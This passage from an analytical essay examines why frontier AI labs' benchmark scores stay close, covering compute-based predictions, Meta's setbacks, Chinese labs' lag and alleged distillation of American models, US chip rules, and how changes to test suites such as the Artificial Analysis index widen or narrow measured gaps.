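Ho and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that mainly compute varied. Their average result converts to about 2.8 ECI points per doubling of compute, or two and a half months. That's slightly lower than the worked example, though it comes from one company's older models, none of which were trained to reason.

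By the same formula, the 7.5-point lead that o1's method gave OpenAI in December 2024 was equivalent to roughly a fourfold advantage in effective compute. Anthropic nearly closed the gap in ten weeks. It could hardly have quadrupled its computing power in that time, so most of the catching up must have come from better methods. This is the clearest sign that the close scores depend on knowledge spreading as well as on similar budgets.

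### Checking the formula against the standings

If chips and money explain the clustering, the labs' computing power should predict their scores. The next table starts from the computing power of the five largest American labs at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. It assumes the labs use equally good methods and devote the same share of their chips to developing models. The last column shows how far each lab actually was behind the ECI leader in August 2026.

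| Lab | Computing power | Predicted gap to OpenAI | Actual gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | – | 0.8 |
| Google | 1.6 million | 0.3 | just over 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 5.8 | between 6 and 7 |

The prediction is about right on how close together the labs are, but poor on their order. It put every lab within six points of the leader, and the largest actual gap was 7.3 points. However, Anthropic was ahead of two labs with more computing power, and Google and Meta were much further behind than their chips would suggest.

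The formula fits the stability of the lag since 2024 better. If all labs increase their effective compute at the same rate, each stays the same number of months behind. The fifth lab's lag of a little over four months in 2024 implies that it had nearly 40% of the leader's effective compute, and its lag of nearly five and a half months in 2026 implies about 30%. Stable differences in resources would produce a steady lag, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that increasingly fierce competition keeps pulling the labs together.

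### Llama 4 and the limits of money

Meta is the hardest case to explain if shared inputs are enough to keep a lab near the frontier. It was within three ECI points of the leader in August 2024. It had plenty of money, many experienced researchers and, according to Epoch AI, one of the four largest stocks of AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. Yet the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 didn't keep it near the frontier. Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and by February 2026 its best public model was more than a year and a half behind on the ECI.

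Meta could read the same papers as everyone else, and DeepSeek had released R1 more than two months before Llama 4. Access to that knowledge wasn't enough, because a lab still has to decide what to build, choose the right data and run a huge training project without major mistakes. Owning many chips isn't enough either, since Microsoft and Amazon are two of the four largest owners and neither is among the twelve labs on the frontier charts. However, they rent out a lot of their computing power instead of using it for their own models.

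Meta's recovery supports the sharing explanation more strongly than its earlier failure undermines it. The company hired heavily at very high pay and had returned to the top three on one Arena-based ranking by summer 2026. We can't tell how much of the recovery came from the new staff and how much from new chips or better management. But the sequence suggests that a lab that falls behind the leading group can catch up in about a year if it has enough money to spend.

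A chart of leading models also has a selection effect, because it mostly shows the labs whose projects worked. Among those labs, inputs probably explain a lot of the closeness in scores, since any lab that wasted its inputs has dropped down the chart.

### Whether labs share more than they used to

Shared inputs can explain why labs' scores are close, but they can explain why the gap narrowed only if sharing increased or resources became more equal. There is some evidence that this happened between 2023 and 2024, when scores converged sharply. Quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, mainly because of Nvidia's H100, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Labs that couldn't get enough chips to match GPT-4 in early 2023 had a much better chance a year later. Meta's free Llama models also gave other labs, such as Stability AI, a starting point.

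The evidence is less clear after 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could study, and several Chinese labs then released open models of their own. This may partly explain why the eighth-ranked lab on the ECI went from nearly 15 points behind in August 2025 to about seven a year later. A breakthrough among the leading labs had opened the gap, and the method then spread to lower-ranked labs.

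Other labs became less open. Alibaba now keeps its best models closed, and by early 2026 Meta had moved away from the open-source policy that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advocated in a July 2024 essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Epoch AI also finds that the gap in training compute between the best open models and the frontier has grown. On the ECI, the whole field hasn't kept converging, and one wouldn't expect it to when some channels are widening and others are narrowing.

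### When rivalry causes the sharing

A supporter of the competition explanation can accept much of this and reply that the labs share so much because they compete. Meta raised its pay offers because it had fallen behind. Chip sales surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies rushed to respond to OpenAI. Openness can also be a competitive move. Baidu cited DeepSeek's success when it gave up its commitment to closed models. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

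In these cases, it makes little sense to separate the effect of rivalry from that of shared inputs. Rivalry increased what there was to share, and the rivals could use money to narrow the gap only because they drew on a shared supply of researchers and chips.

But competition also reduces sharing. It gives labs a reason to keep their methods secret, to pay extra for exclusive training material and to leave a contractor once a rival has a stake in it. A less competitive industry might well publish more. AI researchers freely shared many of their best ideas, including the Transformer, before there was much money in them.

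Scores rise with the logarithm of compute, so if competition eased and every lab halved its spending on compute, each would lose about four points and the gaps between them would stay the same. Anthropic has recently been increasing its spending faster than OpenAI, but most of the other labs can't match that growth. The Chinese labs in particular score much closer to the leaders than their computing power would predict.

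## How the Chinese labs stay close to the leaders

All four labs that first came near the frontier after 2024 are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Xiaomi. If having more competitors keeps the leading models close together, the arrival of these labs should have affected how close the top scores are.

The Chinese labs have made very little difference to how close the top scores are on the ECI. Without them, OpenAI would still be 0.8 points behind Anthropic in the August 2026 standings, and Google would replace Moonshot in third place at almost the same distance from the leader. Meta would replace Alibaba in fifth, increasing the fifth lab's gap from 6.1 points to 7.3, and the number of labs within eight points of the leader would fall from eight to five. The Chinese labs mostly rank just behind the leaders, and none has ever held first place on the ECI.

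This comparison assumes the American labs would have built the same models without Chinese rivals. Whether that's true depends partly on how the Chinese labs keep up.

### Why the measured gaps disagree

Estimates of how far the Chinese labs trail the leaders differ widely. Stanford HAI used Arena ratings in its 2026 survey and concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, and The Straits Times reported its findings in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

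Other estimates of the lag are in months. NDTV reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives one based on dozens of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), calculates lags for open-weight models from the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the most recent scores on that index.

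| Measure | Models compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, overall (Stanford HAI) | Best Chinese and best American | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| LiveBench (The Straits Times) | Best Chinese and best American | September 2026 | 2.3 points, or 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 (yaroslavvb) | Best open-weight and first closed model to match it | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
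| ECI (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed | Average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute study (NDTV) | Chinese open-weight and closed | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Dozens of tests (80,000 Hours) | Best Chinese and American | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Chinese and American | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 (Tom's Hardware) | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 18 points |

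The two percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. On the Arena, a 39-point lead gives the American model a predicted win rate of 56%. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, so the two were predicted to win about equally often. The best Chinese model was again 39 points behind in late November 2026.

On LiveBench, Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. If those scores are shares of the available marks, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more marks than Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The gap between the best US and Chinese models can change a lot with one release. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported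 that it was 6% in June.

Estimates of how many months the Chinese labs are behind depend on the day of measurement. yaroslavvb counts back from the day an open-weight model comes out to the release of the first closed model with the same score, which measures the lag when it is shortest. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so if one is four months behind at launch, it will be ten months behind just before its successor arrives, and seven months behind on average. The lag grows less between releases for open-weight models as a group, because several labs release them at different times.

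Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, yet Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. The averages probably differ because the open-weight one starts in January 2026 and the Chinese one in 2023, and the lag has shortened since then. The AI Security Institute estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In yaroslavvb's estimates, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024.

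SemiAnalysis goes further and says the catch-up time is halving with each "era" of AI. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts consider the first reliable agent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend. A lag of four to seven months fits most measurements from 2026, at least until the autumn.

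### What happened to Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took third place on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Anthropic's leading model and two behind OpenAI's. It also topped the Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, which NDTV reports no Chinese model had done before. K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

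Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use K3. Less than two days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions until it could add more chips.

By late November, Moonshot's best model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored higher than Kimi. The gap grew from three points to 18 partly because the new version of the index added tests on which Chinese models do worse, but the American labs had also released stronger models since July. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put another Chinese model, Z AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

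### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z AI combined, according to Epoch AI. The rough formula for the value of compute predicts that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 13 ECI points behind. Moonshot's K3 was 5.2 points behind the leader in August 2026, the gap the formula predicts for a lab with nearly 40% of the leader's effective compute. If Moonshot has a tenth of the leader's compute, it must be getting about four times as much out of each chip as the leader does. Given K3's margin of error, that multiple could be anywhere from 2.4 to six.

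Epoch AI considers three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up with the leaders: inventing better methods faster than they do, replicating their inventions, and training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders. If a leader has ten times as much compute and both labs become twice as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

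Scarcity seems to encourage invention. DeepSeek developed a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, as well as its form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A poorer lab can also take more risks with new ideas, because a failed training run costs it less. But richer labs can test many more ideas, and experiments use most of a lab's compute. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute on larger models. Reasoning models and many of the field's other major advances came from OpenAI and Google.

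The richer labs also keep most of the researchers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Of the three routes, only inventing faster could put a poorer lab in front, and Epoch AI suspects that this route favours richer labs.

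Replication worked best with reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. That would mean DeepSeek came within three ECI points of o1 with a tenth of the compute. But replication takes months, and the leaders keep improving their models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' results.

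### How much distillation can do

Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. DeepSeek has shown how well it can work by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives their scores on AIME (a maths competition), MATH (a set of maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (the science test). Model size here means the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

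| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How well distillation appears to work depends on the test. The smallest model loses only 13 percentage points on MATH, but 51 on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, which has four answer choices per question, it does little better than guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

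To match a leader, a lab must do well on far more than three tests, and the evidence on broad ability is weaker. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. The mini models do quite a bit worse on some other benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further across a wide range of tasks.

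Distillation is also cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, averaging around 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Those would cost about $1 million at $10 per million tokens, Du's figure for reasoning models in 2025. That is a tiny fraction of what the leaders spend on computing, which explains much of how labs that earn so little can stay so close to them.

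But a lab can't reach the frontier by distillation alone. It has to wait for the leader to release a model, and the leader can keep its best model private or give it only to selected customers. Distilled models may also be better at popular benchmarks than at other work. And to reason well in many settings, a model usually needs its own reinforcement learning, which requires training environments and a lot of compute.

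Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably don't close it. It adds that another breakthrough like reasoning models could change this. The fourfold advantage implied by K3's score fits that conclusion well, but both figures are rough.

### The accusations against the Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says DeepSeek used some requests to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have Claude grade answers for DeepSeek's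 reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, technical details of their requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusation.

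Claude seems to have mattered much more to some of these labs than to others. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange in its estimate for MiniMax. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the small Qwen models, so this campaign alone can hardly explain DeepSeek's position.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger-scale activity. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports its counts of exchanges with Claude: 151 million for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Z AI in June and July. Some of these exchanges may not have been training data. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its customers'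 questions to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim that same month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the accusations as an attack on China's progress, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

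The release dates cast some doubt on US agencies' claim, reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude's Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have improved K3 only in the last stages of training. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

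Anthropic and the American government both have reasons to emphasise copying. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. However, some evidence comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Elon Musk admitted in court that the American lab xAI had also trained its models on OpenAI's outputs.

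Chinese labs have very probably distilled American models on a large scale. But the number of exchanges with those models doesn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese ones, and nobody outside the labs has compared a Chinese flagship model with a version trained without the distilled data.

### Chips and the price war

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Under the formula, a 16-fold gap would mean a lag of about a year, nearly twice the actual lag of Chinese models. But national totals are a poor guide to what any one lab can use, since the leading American labs use only part of their country's chips and some Chinese labs rent chips abroad.

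China's other resources don't make up for its shortage of chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that power is of little use without chips. Chinese labs have little advantage in data either. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, so labs in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

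In November 2026, a new US Commerce Department rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. Operators of data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had more than 2,000 times that amount at the end of 2025. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign providers.

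Huawei's chips are the main alternative. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and has half as much memory. Huawei can connect more chips to compensate, but the chips then have to work together reliably for months. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects it to be clear in 2027 whether they can. Z AI and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba have depended more on Nvidia chips abroad.

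Chinese labs also have little money to spend on chips, partly because they compete so hard on price. China has more than 1,100 large language models, and DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 and needs a shakeout before it can make lasting profits. In June 2026, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million. In August, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion.

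China is a useful test of how far competition alone can take a lab, because its labs have many rivals and strong reasons to improve but thin profits and too few chips. They have stayed close to the leaders without overtaking them. Competition may have helped by forcing them to be efficient, but it also leaves them with less money to close the gap in compute.

### Rivals or followers

One reading of the evidence is that the Chinese labs are independent competitors that put pressure on the leaders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier champions with China's "rotating cast of dozens". DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have each had the best Chinese model at some point, so the Chinese labs would probably stay about as close to the leaders if one of them failed. They have invented some of their own methods, and their prices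 have won them a large share of usage on services such as OpenRouter.

Competitive pressure from Chinese labs is easiest to see in the market for cheaper models. Flagship prices have barely changed in response. Raman and colleagues also found no sign that a stronger rival leads a lab to build a stronger next model. Chinese competition may well have made American labs work harder, but there is little evidence that it changed the leading models' scores.

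The other reading is that the Chinese labs are followers whose lag depends on how long they take to reproduce the leaders' latest advances. MiniMax, for example, is alleged to have trained its models on Claude's outputs, and to have redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A lab that trains this way improves faster when the leader does.

If a Chinese lab stays the same number of months behind the frontier, its gap in points widens when the frontier speeds up. A seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points at the ECI frontier's old pace and means about eight at its newer pace. This may be why Epoch AI finds a fairly steady lag while Tang Jie, the head of Z AI, says the gap may be "actually widening".

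An independent competitor would be more likely to keep its own pace. If a lab kept gaining 6 points a year, the frontier's old pace, while the frontier gained 14, it would fall another 8 points behind every year. The Chinese labs sped up with the leaders, which favours the second reading. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both groups could have sped up simply by learning to train reasoning models.

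Better evidence comes from late 2026, when the Chinese labs began to lose access to American models and chips. Z AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. The same person said the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Another source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

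These accounts are anonymous, and a lab that misses a deadline may prefer to blame the US government. But there is no sign that the Chinese labs had become less eager to catch up, or that fewer of them were competing. Their access to the leaders' models and chips did change. If that is why they slowed down, competition was not enough to keep them close.

Bloomberg Intelligence's Robert Lea argued in October that China's gains cast doubt on whether export controls are useful and whether America's lead will last, but Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. By the formula, a lab's lag would grow from six months to about nine if its effective compute halved relative to the leader's.

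Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he also expects the gap to widen in the near term. He thinks the safeguards against distillation will hurt Chinese labs sooner than the chip rule will, because the safeguards affect the later stages of training and therefore updates to existing models. He expects the chip rule to mainly hold back the large training runs behind new flagship models. In the longer run, he expects the move to domestic chips to make Chinese labs less vulnerable to American restrictions.

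## How the tests bring scores together

Moonshot's gap to the leader on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 3 points in July 2026 to 18 in late November, partly because the tests changed. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced half of the index's tests, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12 with no change in the models. Perhaps the labs were never as close as their scores suggested, and the old tests didn't measure the differences between their models.

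### Why easy tests make models look alike

We can't learn which of two models is better from a question that both get right or both get wrong. As models improve, both get more of a test's questions right, until the test is saturated.

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and their expected scores follow the S-shaped curve used in the ECI, with a slope of 1. The table shows their expected scores on three tests.

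| Difficulty of the test | Model with ability 3 | Model with ability 4 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 3.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

The models are equally far apart in every row, but the gap in their scores is eight times as large on the middle test as on the easy one. A test that is far too hard also pushes the scores together, near zero.

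The easy test gives some evidence of a difference, since the weaker model makes 2.6 times as many mistakes. But with only 100 questions, the gap of 2.9 points is barely larger than its standard error, so it could easily be luck. The easy test would need about nine times as many questions as the middle one to give equally strong evidence that one model is better.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) describes what looks like a real case. Among models released up to March 2026, the five best at coding scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, spanned 9.1 points. Most of these scores came from the labs, and the five models might have been equally good at coding. Still, anyone who looked only at the coding test would have thought the models interchangeable.

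Ho and colleagues say that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. In summer 2026, the blogger datamager estimated when the best models would pass 90% on each test in the Artificial Analysis index. They had already done so on GPQA Diamond, and datamager expected them to do so on Terminal-Bench 2.1 around October and on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, in early 2027. Only two of the tests were still too hard for the best models.

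### What changed on 27 October

Five tests stayed in the index in some form: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA (office work across several business apps), GDP.pdf (questions about long documents), Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers). Together they make up half of version 5.

The other half consists of four new or rebuilt tests. FrontierCode 2.0 joined the index, as did Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks done at a computer's command line. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The new version of CritPt counts only the 40 hardest of its 70 problems.

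Artificial Analysis also moved further towards private tests, whose questions or answers the labs can't see. These now make up 60% of the index, up from 45% in its early September version and 20% over the summer. Artificial Analysis said it wanted to prevent gaming.

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on the new version, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as the best open-weight model with 46, although Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. The best models that people could download, from DeepSeek and Z AI, scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

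The next table shows how much the four new tests contributed to the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's FrontierCode score is an upper limit, because the best open-weight model on that test, from DeepSeek, scored 28%.

| Test | Data | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
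| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard problems | Private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points, so the two models scored nearly the same on the half of the index that carried over.

### Harder, more private or just different?

The gap grew from three points to 12 partly because the new tests spread scores further apart. Many models have several effort settings, which Artificial Analysis scores separately. When the tests changed, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 points to 20, and the difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 to 29. The models had not changed, so the new tests must have spread the same difference in ability over more points. But doubling the three-point gap would bring it only to six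 points. The other six probably come from tests that suit open-weight models less well. This comparison is rough, because extra effort may help more on some kinds of task than on others.

Private data can't be the whole explanation either. Kimi was 25 and 31 percentage points behind on the two public tests, but only 16 behind on CritPt, which is private. In September, Z AI's GLM-5.3 came within about six points of the best score on AutomationBench-AA, also a private test. If open-weight models like these had looked good mainly because their developers trained on public questions, they should have fallen furthest behind on the private tests.

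A new public test has some of the protection of a private one, because labs haven't had time to train for it. That may apply to Terminal-Bench-Science, which had only reached version 0.1. It applies less to HLE-Diamond, because its questions come from an exam that had been public for well over a year.

The new tests also cover different subjects. Two of the four are about science, and a third depends heavily on expert knowledge. Open-weight models were already weak in these areas. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models were six points behind on the whole index in April. On CritPt, they scored between 4% and 12%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. So we can't tell whether Kimi did badly in October because the questions were hard or because they were about physics.

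Some choices widened the gap for technical reasons. To make CritPt harder, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. If Kimi could also solve those 30, its gap to Claude on the full set of 70 would have been nine points instead of 16. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, which the index's previous version of the exam left out. A model that can't process images receives only the text of these questions but is still scored on all 1,000. If it answered half of the other questions correctly and none of these, it would score 36%.

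The weight given to each test also affects how close the scores are. Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model. Moving ten percentage points of weight from Terminal-Bench-Science to that test would have cut Kimi's gap to Claude by at least 2.5 points.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty on the same subject. Without that comparison, the jump from 3 points to 12 is good evidence that the choice of tests matters a great deal, but weak evidence for any one of these causes.

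It also doesn't make 12 the true gap. Artificial Analysis looks for tests that separate the best models, so a new version of the index will tend to show large differences at first, and smaller ones as the labs catch up on its tests.

### The leaders stayed close

Harder tests have so far done much less to separate the leading labs from one another. An earlier overhaul in January 2026 cut the top score from 73 to 50. But the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still scored 50, 49 and 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

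Nearly the same thing happened in October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the day after version 5 came out. A comparison by Google DeepMind gives it 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. If easy tests had been hiding a large lead, it should have shown up after one of these two overhauls.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied with 53 points in early September, but on version 5 they scored 57 and 49. Anthropic stayed level with OpenAI because it had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Opus 5.5 and Astra were one point apart overall but differed more on individual tests. Astra was 11 percentage points ahead on the CritPt problems, and Opus was four points ahead on both HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode.

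Differences of one or two points are also too small to show which model is ahead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of its automatic graders and corrected one test in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

### ARC-AGI-3

Leading models can be far apart on a single new test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, so the test was too hard to show which lab was ahead. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

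Astra was more than 32 percentage points ahead of Opus 5, even though the two models came out six weeks apart. Later that week they were two points apart on the Artificial Analysis index, at 53 and 51.

Any such comparison needs to use the same harness, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare labs. OpenAI instead claims 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, a score the foundation measured with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Changing the harness therefore raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the difference between the two labs' models.

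The gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows that two models with nearly equal overall scores can have very unequal abilities. It doesn't show that OpenAI was far ahead in general, because the puzzles test an unusual skill, and a lab that works hard on that skill may get a big lead on them without improving much at anything else.

### Catching up in coding

An average gap can also shrink because followers catch up quickly in one area. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) started with a chart of how many months open-weight models were behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on the date in the half-joking title.

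Dborin then repeated the calculation for each of 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag across them stayed almost constant, at just under five months. In coding, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks they fell somewhat further behind.

These results are compatible because the index averages scores and Dborin's second chart averages lags. In an index with one coding test and one knowledge test, an open-weight model that scored 70 in coding and 30 in knowledge would have the same average as an older closed model that scored 50 on both. By that measure, the open-weight model would have caught up with the older one, however far behind it was in knowledge.

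Dborin's average is flawed because it counts every benchmark equally, including saturated ones. The lag on those means little, because when all the good models score around 95%, a difference of half a point can change it by months. But the split between coding and everything else is too large to dismiss. It suggests that the convergence on the headline index was mostly in coding, at least for open-weight models. That matters commercially, since coding is one of the main things customers pay for, but it is much narrower than catching up in general.

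### Training for the test

Coding and maths are also the easiest subjects to train for, because a computer can check the answers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, and all three rely heavily on coding or maths. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a newer version of the unusual machine-learning tasks, and it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setting, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

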